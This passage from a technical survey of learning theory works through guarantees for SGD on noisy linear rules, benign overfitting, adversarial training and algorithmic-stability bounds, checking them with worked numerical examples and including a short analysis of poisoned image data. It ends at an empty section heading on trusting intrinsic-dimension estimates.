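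For Gaussian inputs and many others, the network's expected error at some step is at most of order √OPT, up to a logarithmic factor. This holds for every width and any initial weights. A wide enough network could fit random labels, but SGD does not lead it to do so in this setting. The guarantee covers some step before a stated limit, not necessarily the last, so in practice one needs separate validation examples to find it.

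### What the distribution must satisfy

The theorem has explicit constants. For the cross-entropy loss and any γ > 0, the error at the good step is at most

(4/α)·[ OPT + (C/γ)·(1 + log(1/OPT))·OPT + φ(γ) ],

where φ(γ) limits the share of inputs within a distance γ of the best rule's boundary, and C describes the tails of the distribution. There are three conditions:

- *Light tails.* In every direction v of length 1, the probability that |v·x| exceeds t is at most e^(−t/C). This excludes heavy-tailed data, where a few mislabelled inputs far from the boundary could outweigh all the others.
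- *A finite mean squared length.* The learning rate may be at most 1/E‖x‖², which is 1/d if every coordinate has a variance of 1. The number of steps then grows in proportion to d.
- *Few inputs near the boundary.* For a useful bound, φ(γ) has to shrink with γ. It does so in proportion to γ if the density of v·x stays below a fixed limit in every direction, a property called anti-concentration. This excludes data that pile up on the boundary.

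Standard Gaussians and suitably scaled uniform distributions on convex sets meet all three. Data on a low-dimensional subspace violate anti-concentration, because every input has the value 0 in any direction perpendicular to the subspace. But the theorem only requires φ(γ) to be small for the best rule, so it can still apply to such data. If no inputs lie within γ₀ of the boundary, φ(γ₀) is zero and the bound improves to order OPT/γ₀, again up to a logarithmic factor.

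The factor 1/α rules out the ordinary ReLU, for which α = 0. The linear rule also has no offset, so its boundary passes through the origin.

Fast training requires some assumption about the inputs. Frei, Cao and Gu cite a 2016 hardness result that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of order OPT for every distribution.

### Where the square root comes from

The proof extends the classical argument for the perceptron, an early algorithm for learning linear rules.

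1. Let v* be the best rule, with length 1. Build a reference network in which neuron j has the input weights v*/√m or −v*/√m, with the sign of aⱼ. All its weights together have length 1. Let H be the inner product of the trained weights with these reference weights.
2. A step on an example that v* classifies correctly, at a distance of at least γ from the boundary, raises H. A correctly classified example closer to the boundary may add almost nothing. A misclassified one can lower H, and the further it lies from the boundary, the more it can do so.
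3. On average, a step therefore raises H by at least ηγ(αE − ξ). Here E is a smoothed error rate of the network, and ξ is at most the bracket in the bound above.
4. The mean squared length of the weights grows by at most 3η per step, so their length grows only like the square root of the number of steps.
5. H cannot exceed that length. If E stayed above 2ξ/α, H would grow in proportion to the number of steps and eventually overtake it. So E must fall to 2ξ/α at some step, and the error rate is at most 2E.

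A small γ leaves few inputs in the strip where steps achieve little, but it gives the misclassified inputs a weight of 1/γ. When φ(γ) is proportional to γ, we minimise a sum of the form OPT/γ + γ, which is smallest at γ = √OPT.

(The published corollary for anti-concentrated data allows a number of steps of order 1/OPT³, other factors aside. Substituting γ = √OPT into the theorem gives 1/OPT², so the corollary is more cautious than it needs to be.)

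### One wrong label in a hundred

If OPT is 1%, its square root is 10%, ten times the error of the best linear rule. Guaranteeing an error of 1% would require OPT = 0.01%. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the constants.

For standard Gaussian inputs, C is about 1.25 and φ(γ) is at most 0.80γ. The bracket then has a minimum of 0.48, at γ ≈ 0.30, which gives a bound of 1.93/α. This is vacuous even for α = 1, when the network is a linear function. The bound is better than random guessing only if OPT is below about 0.04% for α = 1, or about 0.0003% for α = 0.1.

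When a linear rule is fitted by least squares to unlimited Gaussian data, the fitted weights are the average of y·x, so we can calculate how much damage wrong labels can do. Suppose an adversary flips 1% of the labels, chosen to move the weights as far as possible in one direction perpendicular to v*. The weights then turn by about 0.068 radians, and the error rate on the corrupted labels rises from 1% to 2.9%. The loss is different from the theorem's and the model is simpler, but the resulting error is much closer to OPT than to its square root. Frei, Cao and Gu also mention an earlier method, designed for linear rules, that reaches an error of order OPT on a broad class of distributions including the Gaussian, so the square root isn't a limit on what algorithms can learn.

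Their experiments support this. They drew inputs from two Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and removed every point within 0.5 of the vertical axis. Then they flipped every label within a distance b of the axis and 10% of the labels farther away. With b = 2.04, OPT is 25%. A network with 1,000 neurons and α = 0.1, trained on 20,000 examples, had an accuracy of almost exactly 1 − OPT for every OPT up to 30%.

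The network did no better than a line, although a classifier that reversed its prediction inside the flipped strip would have an error of only about 8% at b = 2.04. Changing the learning rate, the scale of the initial weights or the number of passes over the data made no real difference. Networks with trainable offsets and output weights came close to this better rule, but only with sufficiently large initial weights, and so did a network with three hidden layers. The theorem covers any initial weights, so it cannot explain this dependence. It describes how a network comes to match a linear rule, which tends to happen early in training, and explains little of what the network learns beyond that.

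### Fitting the wrong labels

Networks trained for many passes often fit incorrect training labels, but they can still predict well on new data. This is called benign overfitting. In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) study two-layer networks trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, with data from two well-separated classes and a constant fraction of the labels corrupted. They prove that the network can fit every training label, including the corrupted ones, and still reach the best error rate that any method can guarantee.

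Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that overfitting that is harmless on ordinary inputs can be harmful under adversarial attack, even if the true function is robust. They obtain a similar result for two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their initial values.

A linear example shows how this can happen. Let the first input coordinate have a standard deviation of 1, and add a million coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.001 each. The true output is the first coordinate, but each of 100 training labels is too high or too low by 1. The million small coordinates of each training input form a vector of length about 1, nearly perpendicular to the corresponding vector of every other input. We can therefore fit the labels to within about 0.01 by adjusting the true function's weights. We add an input's vector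 if its label is too high and subtract it if the label is too low. This changes the output on a new input by only about 0.01. But it also increases the length of the weight vector from 1 to about 10, so an adversary who can move the input by 0.1 can shift the output by about 1, compared with 0.1 for the true function.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible error, both with and without an attack. The result assumes moderate perturbations and data drawn from a mixture of two classes with light tails.

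### Adversarial training of linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst perturbation, so adversarial training can minimise the true worst-case loss. A perturbation of Euclidean length r lowers the margin by up to r‖w‖, where w is the weight vector. A perturbation of up to r in every coordinate lowers it by up to r times the sum of the absolute weights.

Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, use this to prove a robust counterpart of the √OPT bound. Their method is full-batch gradient descent on the perturbed examples, not SGD. Let OPTᵣ be the lowest robust error that any linear rule achieves at radius r under the attack in question. The proof goes through three stages:

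1. The worst-case training loss is convex, so gradient descent brings it close to its minimum while the weights stay bounded.
2. Because the weights stay bounded, the worst-case loss on new data is close to the worst-case loss on the training data.
3. A low worst-case loss implies a low robust error as long as few inputs lie near the boundary, and anti-concentration ensures this.

They also analyse an S-shaped loss, which levels off for badly misclassified examples, so a mislabelled input far from the boundary cannot dominate training. The last two columns of the table use OPTᵣ = 1% and omit constants and logarithms. The dimensions are those of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

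| Attack | Loss | Order of the robust error | d = 784 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Cross-entropy | √OPTᵣ | 10% | 10% |
| Per coordinate | Cross-entropy | d^(1/4)·√OPTᵣ + √d·OPTᵣ | 81% | vacuous |
| Euclidean | S-shaped | OPTᵣ | 1% | 1% |
| Per coordinate | S-shaped | d^(1/4)·OPTᵣ | 5.3% | 7.4% |

The second term in the per-coordinate bound for cross-entropy is the square of the first, so it dominates only when the bound is already vacuous.

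The factor d^(1/4) comes from the same compromise as before. For a per-coordinate attack, it is natural to scale a rule so that the absolute values of its weights add up to 1. Its Euclidean length can then be as small as 1/√d, and the share of inputs within γ of the boundary on that scale can be of order √d·γ. Minimising OPTᵣ/γ + √d·γ gives d^(1/4)·√OPTᵣ. With the S-shaped loss, the worst case is a rule that uses a single coordinate. The factor d^(1/4) disappears if the best rule weights all coordinates equally.

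OPTᵣ itself depends just as strongly on the attack. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian with d = 784, the labels are clean, and the adversary may change each coordinate by up to 0.01. If the label depends on one coordinate, the true rule fails only on the 0.8% of inputs that lie within 0.01 of its boundary. If the label depends equally on all 784, the changes can together move an input 0.28 towards the boundary, and the true rule has a robust error of 22%. A bound in terms of OPTᵣ is useful only if some linear rule is robust.

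Zou and colleagues state that theirs are the first guarantees for adversarial training on noisy data. Two earlier results required a linear rule that separates the classes perfectly, with a gap. Zou and colleagues instead assume anti-concentration, which holds for the same Gaussian-like distributions as in the theorem on networks. Without any assumption on the inputs, whether a robust linear rule can be learned efficiently depends on the kind of label noise. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) proves that it can if the labels are flipped at random. If an adversary chooses the flips, doing even slightly better than guessing is intractable, with or without an attack on the inputs.

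### Two-layer networks under attack

There are fewer results for adversarially trained networks, because the loss is no longer convex and the formula for the worst perturbation no longer applies. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Arora, 2024) cites two papers from the same year that prove both convergence and generalisation. Wang and colleagues assume noisy linear separability, which means that a linear rule fits the data once the wrong labels are excluded. Mianjy and Arora assume robust realisability, which means that some network correctly classifies every input and all its allowed perturbations.

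Neither assumption implies the other. Robust realisability rules out wrong labels, but it allows classes that no linear rule can separate. For example, the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) could have one label and the points (1, −1) and (−1, 1) the other. Every linear rule through the origin misclassifies at least half of these points, but a network can classify all four correctly, even when each is moved by a distance of almost 1.

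Other guarantees assume the lazy regime, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2022 paper proved that this regime conflicts with robustness, which makes it a poor basis for a theory of adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues avoid all these assumptions by basing their bounds on algorithmic stability.

### Gaussian data: computing the error

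If the inputs are Gaussian and the model depends on them only through w·x, a few numbers determine its error, and in high dimensions those numbers change predictably during training. Researchers have long used this to describe SGD in ordinary training, first for inputs with the same variance in every direction and more recently for general covariances. For adversarial training, earlier work had computed the exact error of the final solution when the number of examples and the dimension grow in proportion, and had described SGD with a vanishing learning rate. Sabelli's *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (July 2026) gives the whole learning curve of SGD for learning rates that don't vanish.

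The inputs come from one or two Gaussian classes, and the model can be one such as linear or logistic regression. Each training step draws a new example, applies its worst perturbation of Euclidean length r, and updates the weights with learning rate η/d. Time is the number of steps divided by d.

A system of differential equations then describes training. For each principal direction of the data, it tracks the squared size of the weights in that direction and their overlap with the true weights. With two classes, it also tracks their overlap with the class centres. The equations are coupled because the update in every direction depends on the current error and the total length of the weights. Over any fixed time span in which the solution stays well behaved, the adversarial loss of SGD differs from the predicted curve by at most a constant times d^(−ε), for any ε below ½. The prediction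 is therefore exact only in the limit of large d, but in Sabelli's simulations the curves approached it as d grew.

For linear regression with inputs centred at zero, the adversarial loss has a simple form. Let L be half the mean squared error without an attack. The worst perturbation adds r‖w‖ to the absolute error on each example, so the loss becomes

L + r·√(2/π)·‖w‖·√(2L) + r²‖w‖²/2.

The middle term contains √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 because that is the mean absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable.

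Sabelli shows that adversarial training here resembles ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the weights. The effective learning rate and effective penalty change during training and depend only on the ratio q = ‖w‖/√(2L). The penalty is strong while the error is large compared with the weights. As the fit improves, the penalty weakens and the effective learning rate rises.

Suppose the covariance is the identity, the labels are noise-free and the true weights have length 1. With a very small learning rate, SGD approaches the true weights when r is below 0.80, as it would without an attack, and zero when r is above 1.25. Between these values it approaches a shortened copy of the true weights. At r = 1 the copy is exactly half as long and has an adversarial loss of 0.449, compared with 0.5 for both the true weights and the zero vector.

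### No safe constant learning rate

The attack also changes which learning rates keep SGD stable. In ordinary noise-free regression with this covariance, the expected distance to the true weights shrinks at every step if the learning rate η is below 2. Under attack, the largest η that brings the weights closer to the best solution depends on the current weights. For r = 1 and tiny random initial weights, it starts at 1 and falls to 0 as the weights approach the best solution, so no constant learning rate guarantees that they keep getting closer until they reach it.

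This happens because each perturbed example still has an error at the best solution. As at any minimum without an exact fit, the gradients cancel only on average, so SGD keeps moving.

How much this costs follows from Sabelli's equation for the limit of training. At r = 1 its solution is q = 1 for every learning rate below 2, and the adversarial loss settles at

0.449/(1 − η/2),

provided that q converges, as it did in the simulations. In each single direction the weights still end up close to half the true ones. But the small random errors in all d directions add up, and at η = 0.5 they account for a quarter of the squared length of w.

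### What an inequality loses

Sabelli also proves upper and lower bounds on the adversarial loss that hold throughout training when η is below 1, so we can compare them with the exact value. The proof first bounds the loss in terms of a simpler curve that leaves out the randomness of SGD. For r = 1, this bound settles at 0.5/(1 − η). The proof then replaces the curve with a constant valid at all times, which is 12.5·(1 + η)/(1 − η) for initial weights close to zero. The corresponding lower bound is 0.25 for every η.

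| η | Exact limit of the loss | Bound after the first stage | Final bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.449 | 0.50 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.473 | 0.56 | 15.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.599 | 1.00 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.817 | 5.00 | 237.5 |

For small learning rates, the first stage loosens the bound only a little, by about 11% as η goes to zero. Most of the slack comes from the second stage, which allows for the worst case at any time during training. The final bound is tight enough for the paper, which uses it only to show that the loss stays finite.

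But even the first-stage bound is too loose to establish that training is worthwhile. A model that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0.5, and neither upper bound ever falls below that. The exact curve shows that adversarial training beats always outputting 0 only if η is below about 0.2, and that at η = 0.5 SGD ends up about 20% worse than the constant output.

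## Arbitrary data: bounds from changing one training example

Bounds based on algorithmic stability let the inputs lie anywhere and assume only that training and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. They restrict the loss and the length of training instead. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, call a training method ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one example in any training set changes the resulting model's expected loss by at most ε at every possible example, where the expectation is over the random choices of SGD. This property concerns the whole training run, unlike linear stability, which concerns a single minimum.

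The expected generalisation gap of such a method is at most ε. The proof swaps examples:

1. The training error is the average loss on examples that the model has trained on.
2. Replace training example i with a fresh example z and train again. The new model has trained on z, so its expected loss on z equals the original model's expected loss on example i.
3. The original model has not trained on z, so its expected loss on z is the expected population error.
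4. The training sets of the two models differ in one example, so the two expected losses on z differ by at most ε.

The result holds on average over training sets, and it bounds only the gap between training and test error. A method that returns the same model whatever its training data is perfectly stable, even if that model is bad.

### Two runs that differ in one example

To bound ε for SGD, Hardt and colleagues compare two runs. They assume that the loss on every example is convex in the parameters and that its gradient has length at most L. The loss must also be β-smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in the parameters. Logistic regression with bounded inputs meets these conditions, but the loss of a network with several trained layers is not convex in its parameters.

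Both runs start from the same parameters and use one example per step, drawn from the same position in each run's training set. The two training sets differ at only one position.

1. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs draw the same example. If the learning rate is at most 2/β, a step on a convex loss never increases the distance between them. On a parabola with curvature h, for instance, the step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηh, which lies between −1 and 1.
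2. With probability 1/n, they draw the position that differs. Each run moves by at most ηL, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL.
3. The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2ηL/n per step.
4. The loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. After T steps with learning rates ηₜ, this gives

ε ≤ (2L²/n)·Σ ηₜ.

With L = 1, η = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.02 after one pass over the data and 0.2 after ten. At a constant learning rate, the bound depends on the number of passes, T/n, but not on n itself. For a fixed number of passes, more data tightens the bound only if the learning rate falls as n grows.

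A lower learning rate also slows the fit, so Hardt and colleagues balance the two effects. Let D be the distance from the starting point to the best fit on the training data. With a suitable learning rate, the average of the parameters over training has an expected population error at most

(DL/√n)·√((n + 2T)/T)

above the expected minimum of the training error. The second factor is √3 after one pass and approaches √2 with further passes. The classical bound for a single pass is DL/√n above the lowest population error, but it does not allow SGD to use an example twice. The new bound does, although the suitable learning rate then falls roughly in proportion to 1/T.

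If the loss has curvature of at least γ in every direction, for example because of weight decay, each step on a shared example brings the two runs closer together. The bound is then 2L²/(γn), however long training lasts.

### Networks and the burn-in period

Without convexity, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + ηβ. Hardt and colleagues still obtain a bound because the runs stay identical until SGD draws the changed example. The probability that this happens within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. If the learning rate at step t is at most c/t, later steps can magnify a difference by a factor of only about (T/t₀)^(βc). For a loss between 0 and 1, the best choice of t₀ gives

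ε ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).

For 20 passes over 50,000 examples (T = 1,000,000), with L = 1, β = 10 and c = 0.1, the bound is 0.018. The best t₀ is about 450, and the probability that SGD has drawn the changed example by that step is below 1%.

The learning rate in this example is extremely small. Its sum over all million steps is about 1.4, which a constant rate of 0.1 reaches in 15 steps. With c = 1, the learning rate is ten times larger and the bound rises to 6.7, which is vacuous.

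In practice, networks often train at a constant learning rate for long periods, and the same argument then gives a bound that grows exponentially with T. Hardt and colleagues measured how fast the runs separate by training networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a text collection, then replacing one training example and repeating the run with the same random seed. The distance between the two runs' parameters grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theoretical bound grew exponentially. Halving the learning rate roughly halved the generalisation gap.

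On ImageNet, the distance grew much faster when the replaced example came at the very start of training, which supports the burn-in argument. Full-batch gradient descent uses every example from the first step, so it has no burn-in period, and Hardt and colleagues could not prove a reasonable bound for it without convexity. They also left open whether SGD remains stable with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) concludes that it does.

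### What the lower bounds match

A model with one parameter w illustrates uniform stability. Each example has a sign s, either 1 or −1, and its loss is s·w. Each time SGD draws the example, it moves w by −ηs. Changing one example's sign therefore shifts the final w by 2ηT/n on average, which equals the convex bound for L = 1.

The actual gap depends on the distribution. If the signs are fair coin flips, all values of w do equally well on new data, but SGD follows whichever sign is more common in the training set. The expected gap is then ηT/n, half the bound. If every sign is 1, training examples and new examples are identical and the gap is zero. Uniform stability is 2ηT/n in both cases, because its definition covers all possible training sets, including those the distribution never produces.

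*Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves lower bounds for smooth losses. For convex and strongly convex losses, these have the same order in n and T as the upper bounds of Hardt and colleagues. Both lower bounds concern the worst pair of training sets, so they rule out a general upper bound of better order but do not predict a large error on any given data set.

For non-convex losses with learning rate a/(βt), Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of T^a/(6n^(1+a)) for small a. They also state an upper bound of 2L²T^a/n^(1+a) for SGD that goes through the examples in random order. This would improve greatly on the bound above, but a small example shows that it cannot hold as stated.

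1. Take 100 examples, a learning rate of 1/t and two passes, with a = β = L = 1. For 99 examples, the loss is −w²/2 between −1 and 1 and continues as straight lines outside. The last example has loss w in one training set and −w in the other.
2. Both runs start at w = 0, where the shared loss is flat, and stay there until SGD draws the last example at some step k. They then move to −1/k and 1/k.
3. Every later step pushes them further apart. If k is 13 or less, they end at least 2 apart.
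4. Averaged over k, the final distance is at least 0.5, and so is the difference in the loss w. The stated upper bound is 0.04.

The error probably lies in how Zhang and colleagues average over k. The limit they average still contains the factor 1/n for the chance of drawing the changed example, although that draw is certain for a given k. As the number of examples grows with the number of passes fixed, the difference in this construction shrinks as √T/n. The original bound has the same order when βc = 1, so its rate is correct here.

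Zhang and colleagues also construct a smooth non-convex loss for which stability worsens exponentially with T at a constant learning rate. The theorem places no limit on the gradient, and with one the runs cannot separate exponentially for long, but the bound still becomes useless. In the example above, at a constant rate of 0.1, the runs are at least 2 apart within 25 steps of drawing the changed training example, no matter when they draw it, and adding more training examples does not help. A useful bound for networks at constant learning rates therefore needs an assumption beyond smoothness.

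### On-average stability

*Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kuzborskij and Lampert, 2017) replaces the worst case with an average. On-average stability is the expected change in the loss on z when z replaces a training example, with z and the training set drawn from the distribution. In the example with signs, on-average stability is ηT/n for coin flips and zero for identical signs, which equals the generalisation gap in both cases.

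Their theorems cover a single pass over the data. In the convex case, the changed example separates the runs by the actual lengths of its gradients, which may be far below L. On average, a gradient is at most as long as the gradient of the population error plus σ, where σ² limits the variance of the gradients. Steps along a long population gradient also lower the population error quickly, and it can fall only from its initial value R₁ to its minimum R*. With a learning rate of c/√t, the bound is of order

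√(c(R₁ − R*))·T^(1/4)/n + cσ√T/n.

Ignoring c and other constants, for one pass over 10,000 examples the first term is 0.001·√(R₁ − R*) and the second is 0.01·σ, while the uniform bound is of order 0.01. A good starting point therefore helps only if the gradients also vary little between examples.

In the non-convex case, Kuzborskij and Lampert multiply T in the formula of Hardt and colleagues by the expected population error after training, and replace β with a number γ ≤ β. γ depends on the average curvature at the starting point, on R₁ − R* and on σ. They also assume that the curvature changes at a limited rate as the parameters move. They suggest choosing among several starting points, such as networks trained on related tasks, by measuring loss and curvature on the training data. If the training error goes to zero, the bound for one pass improves to order 1/n.

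They compared the bounds on MNIST with a convolutional network of 18,000 parameters. The data-dependent bound was about ten times smaller than the uniform one, and smaller still when SGD started from a partly trained network. But the theorem does not cover these runs, which used c = 0.001. It requires c ≤ 1/β, which is about 0.0006 for their estimate of β ≈ 1,692, and also c ≤ 1/(4(2β ln T)²), which is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 10,000 steps. With c that small and gradients no larger than 78.7, the largest they measured, SGD could move the parameters by a total of only about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

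### Why the adversarial loss is not smooth

Even if the ordinary loss is smooth, the worst-case loss within an attack radius r can have kinks, because a small change in the parameters can change which input is worst.

For example, take the model wx, the training example x = 1 with label 1, the loss ½(wx − 1)² and r = 0.1. The worst input is 0.9 if w is slightly above zero and 1.1 if w is slightly below. The slope of the worst-case loss therefore jumps from −1.1 to −0.9 at w = 0.

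Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, describe such losses as approximately smooth. The gradients at two parameter settings W and W′ differ by at most

β‖W − W′‖ + ν, with ν = 2Lₓr,

where Lₓ limits how fast the parameter gradient changes as the input moves. The factor 2 arises because the worst inputs for W and W′ can lie on opposite sides of x. In the example, Lₓ is 1 near w = 0, so ν = 0.2, exactly the size of the jump.

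The two runs can now separate by ην even when they draw the same example, which happens at almost every step. In the convex case, with learning rates of at most 1/β, the bound on the gap becomes

L·(ν + 2L/n)·Σ ηₜ.

The extra term grows with the attack radius and training time, and it does not shrink with n. With L = Lₓ = 1 and 50,000 examples, it exceeds the ordinary term when r is above 0.00002.

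Xiao and colleagues also give a loss for which the distance between the runs is at least of order νη√T + LηT/n, so their upper and lower bounds do not determine whether the extra distance grows like T or √T. One of their lemmas settles this for convex losses, although they do not use it this way.

1. Take two parameter settings at distance δ and let g be the difference between their gradients on the same example. By the lemma, the inner product of g with the difference between the parameters is at least (‖g‖ − ν)²/β if ‖g‖ > ν. Convexity ensures that it is never negative.
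2. One step changes δ² by η²‖g‖² minus 2η times this inner product. If η is at most 1/β, the change is at most 2η²ν².
3. Kinks therefore add at most 2η²ν² per step to the squared distance, and after T steps they account for a distance of at most √2·νη√T. Each draw of the changed example adds up to 2ηL, as before.

The gap is then at most √2·Lνη√T + 2L²ηT/n, and the distance between the runs has the same order as the lower bound.

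The table uses L = Lₓ = 1, η = 0.01, n = 50,000 and a per-pixel radius of r = 8/255. The third row is a bound that Xing and colleagues took in 2021 from a theorem on arbitrary non-smooth convex losses. It does not depend on r, so it stays large even when the attack is negligible.

| Bound on the gap, convex loss | 1 pass | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Extra term growing with T (Xiao and colleagues) | 31 | 314 |
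| Arbitrary non-smooth loss, constants omitted | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Extra term growing with √T | 0.22 | 0.83 |

For a loss between 0 and 1, only the √T version gives a non-vacuous bound under attack. The classical single-pass bound of DL/√n does not require smoothness, so one pass of adversarial training with convex losses and a suitable learning rate generalises at any attack radius. The extra term matters when SGD uses the examples repeatedly.

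### Robust overfitting

In long adversarial training, robust error on test images often starts to rise while robust error on training images keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter named this "robust overfitting" in 2020. Xiao and colleagues reproduced it with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers), and with a larger network on ImageNet.

They explain it by adding the error from incomplete training to their convex bound. At a constant learning rate, the sum is

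LνηT + 2L²ηT/n + D²/(ηT) + L²η.

As T grows, the third term falls and the first two rise. The sum is smallest at T = D/(η·√(Lν + 2L²/n)). With the values from the table, this minimum comes about 40 times earlier than without an attack, for any D and η. Averaging the parameters over training halves the two rising terms, which Xiao and colleagues offer as a reason why averaging reduces robust overfitting in practice.

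The experiments used a constant learning rate of 0.01 and radii from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii, as the bound suggests. The decline was closer to linear in T for small radii and closer to √T for large ones. The convex theorem cannot explain this difference, because it gives a rate of √T at every radius and the networks' losses are not convex.

The bound also fits the timing of overfitting poorly. In their runs with a decreasing learning rate, overfitting began around epoch 100, just when the rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 and the bound started growing ten times more slowly. Approximate smoothness may explain why long adversarial training is risky, but not why overfitting begins when the steps become smaller.

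### Poisoned data and data-dependent bounds

Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, combine approximate smoothness with on-average stability. Their bounds depend on the initial robust error and the variance of the gradients, not only on worst-case constants, but their main theorems cover only a single pass. In the convex case, the distribution affects only terms that contain a factor 1/n. The extra term LνηT is unchanged, so the data-dependent bound for one pass in the table would still be above 31.

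For non-convex losses, the bound replaces β with a smaller, data-dependent γ, as in Kuzborskij and Lampert's work. This also requires assuming that the curvature changes at a limited rate with both the parameters and the input. The bound contains the trained network's robust error, so evaluating the bound requires an estimate of that error, which is the quantity of interest.

Wang and colleagues compare this with a worst-case formula based on the analysis of Xiao and colleagues. In the earlier example with 20 passes and c = 0.1, an attack radius of 8/255 with Lₓ = 1 raises the worst-case bound from 0.018 to 0.71. Under attack, this bound no longer tends to zero as n grows for a fixed number of passes. Wang and colleagues state that their own bound has a rate of n^(−1/(1+cγ)) after one pass, but this is correct only without an attack. Under attack, a term proportional to nν cancels the factor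 1/n.

The dependence on the distribution is useful for studying poisoned data, where someone slightly alters the training images to damage the resulting network. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and measured the robust gap between poisoned training images and equally poisoned test images. Effective poisoning made the gap smaller. In a similar test on CIFAR-100, stronger poisoning reduced both the gap and the robust test accuracy.

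A worst-case bound cannot reflect this, because it stays the same when the distribution changes. The data-dependent bound can fall when poisoning makes the altered images easier to fit. But a small gap on poisoned data means only that the network does about equally well on poisoned training and test images. It doesn't limit the robust error on clean images, which the poisoning is meant to increase.

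### Bounds that depend on the attack

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, drop the assumption that training finds the worst perturbation. They allow any rule for perturbing the training inputs and a different rule for the test inputs. Their bounds depend on how far the perturbed input moves when the parameters change. They call the largest ratio of input movement to parameter change the expansiveness of the attack, ignoring parameter changes below a chosen size.

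If the expansiveness q stays bounded however small the parameter changes are, the gap is at most of order

(1/n)·Σ (2 + qΓ/β)^t, with the sum over t from 0 to T,

where Γ plays the role of Lₓ. This bound vanishes as n grows with T fixed, which those of Xiao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do not. The price is exponential growth with T. For L = 1, β = 10 and 50,000 examples, it exceeds 1 after 17 steps even if q = 0, when the perturbation doesn't depend on the parameters at all. A single pass takes 50,000 steps. For convex losses, the 2 in the formula becomes a 1, so the growth is exponential only if q is positive.

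The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), behaves worse than this formula suggests. In its usual form, PGD moves each pixel up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel. A tiny change in the parameters can flip many signs at once and move a perturbed CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of up to about 3.5 when r = 8/255. The expansiveness then grows without limit as the parameter changes shrink, and the bound tends to a constant instead of zero.

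Tian and Mao tested this explanation by replacing the sign function with a smooth approximation. Smoother versions led to smaller generalisation gaps, in line with the theory. However, the original sign attack was stronger, even on the training images, and networks trained against the smoother versions did not always withstand it. The sign function seems to make the search for damaging inputs more effective but the resulting robustness harder to generalise, so replacing it narrows the gap without necessarily lowering the robust error.

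Zhang, Wang and Arora's 2024 theorem on adversarially trained two-layer networks holds for any data distribution and any initial weights, but only if the activation is smooth and the network is wide enough. Training must also stop early to keep the bound small.

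## Do real data meet the assumptions, and how close do the bounds come to measured error?

Bounds from algorithmic stability hold for any data but rarely give useful values for networks. Most other bounds depend on properties of the data that researchers can try to measure, such as the number of dimensions the data occupy and the distances between images. In standard image datasets the classes are far enough apart to allow robust classifiers, but the training images are much too sparse for a covering argument.

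### Estimates of intrinsic dimension

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used distances between neighbouring images to estimate the dimension of seven datasets. If data evenly fill an m-dimensional set, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows as r^m. Doubling the radius therefore doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. With Tⱼ for the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

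m ≈ 1 / (average of log(Tₖ/Tⱼ)),

where the average runs over all images and all j below a chosen k.

As k rose from 3 to 20, the estimate rose from 7 to 13 for MNIST, from 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and from 26 to 43 for ImageNet. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values, so even an estimate of 43 is tiny in comparison. Pope and colleagues write that the order of the datasets doesn't depend on k, but CelebA, a set of face photographs, has a lower estimate than CIFAR-100 at k = 3 and a higher one at k = 20.

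The method's estimates settled near 10 when it was tested on pictures from an image generator with only ten freely varying inputs. These pictures are by construction a smooth function of a few numbers, so they may suit the method better than photographs do.

A second experiment used ResNet-18 networks trained to tell apart two dog breeds in generated pictures. When the picture generator had more free inputs, the networks needed more training examples to reach the same test error, while the number of pixels made almost no difference. This supports the theorems whose rates depend on m rather than d.

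### How far to trust the estimates

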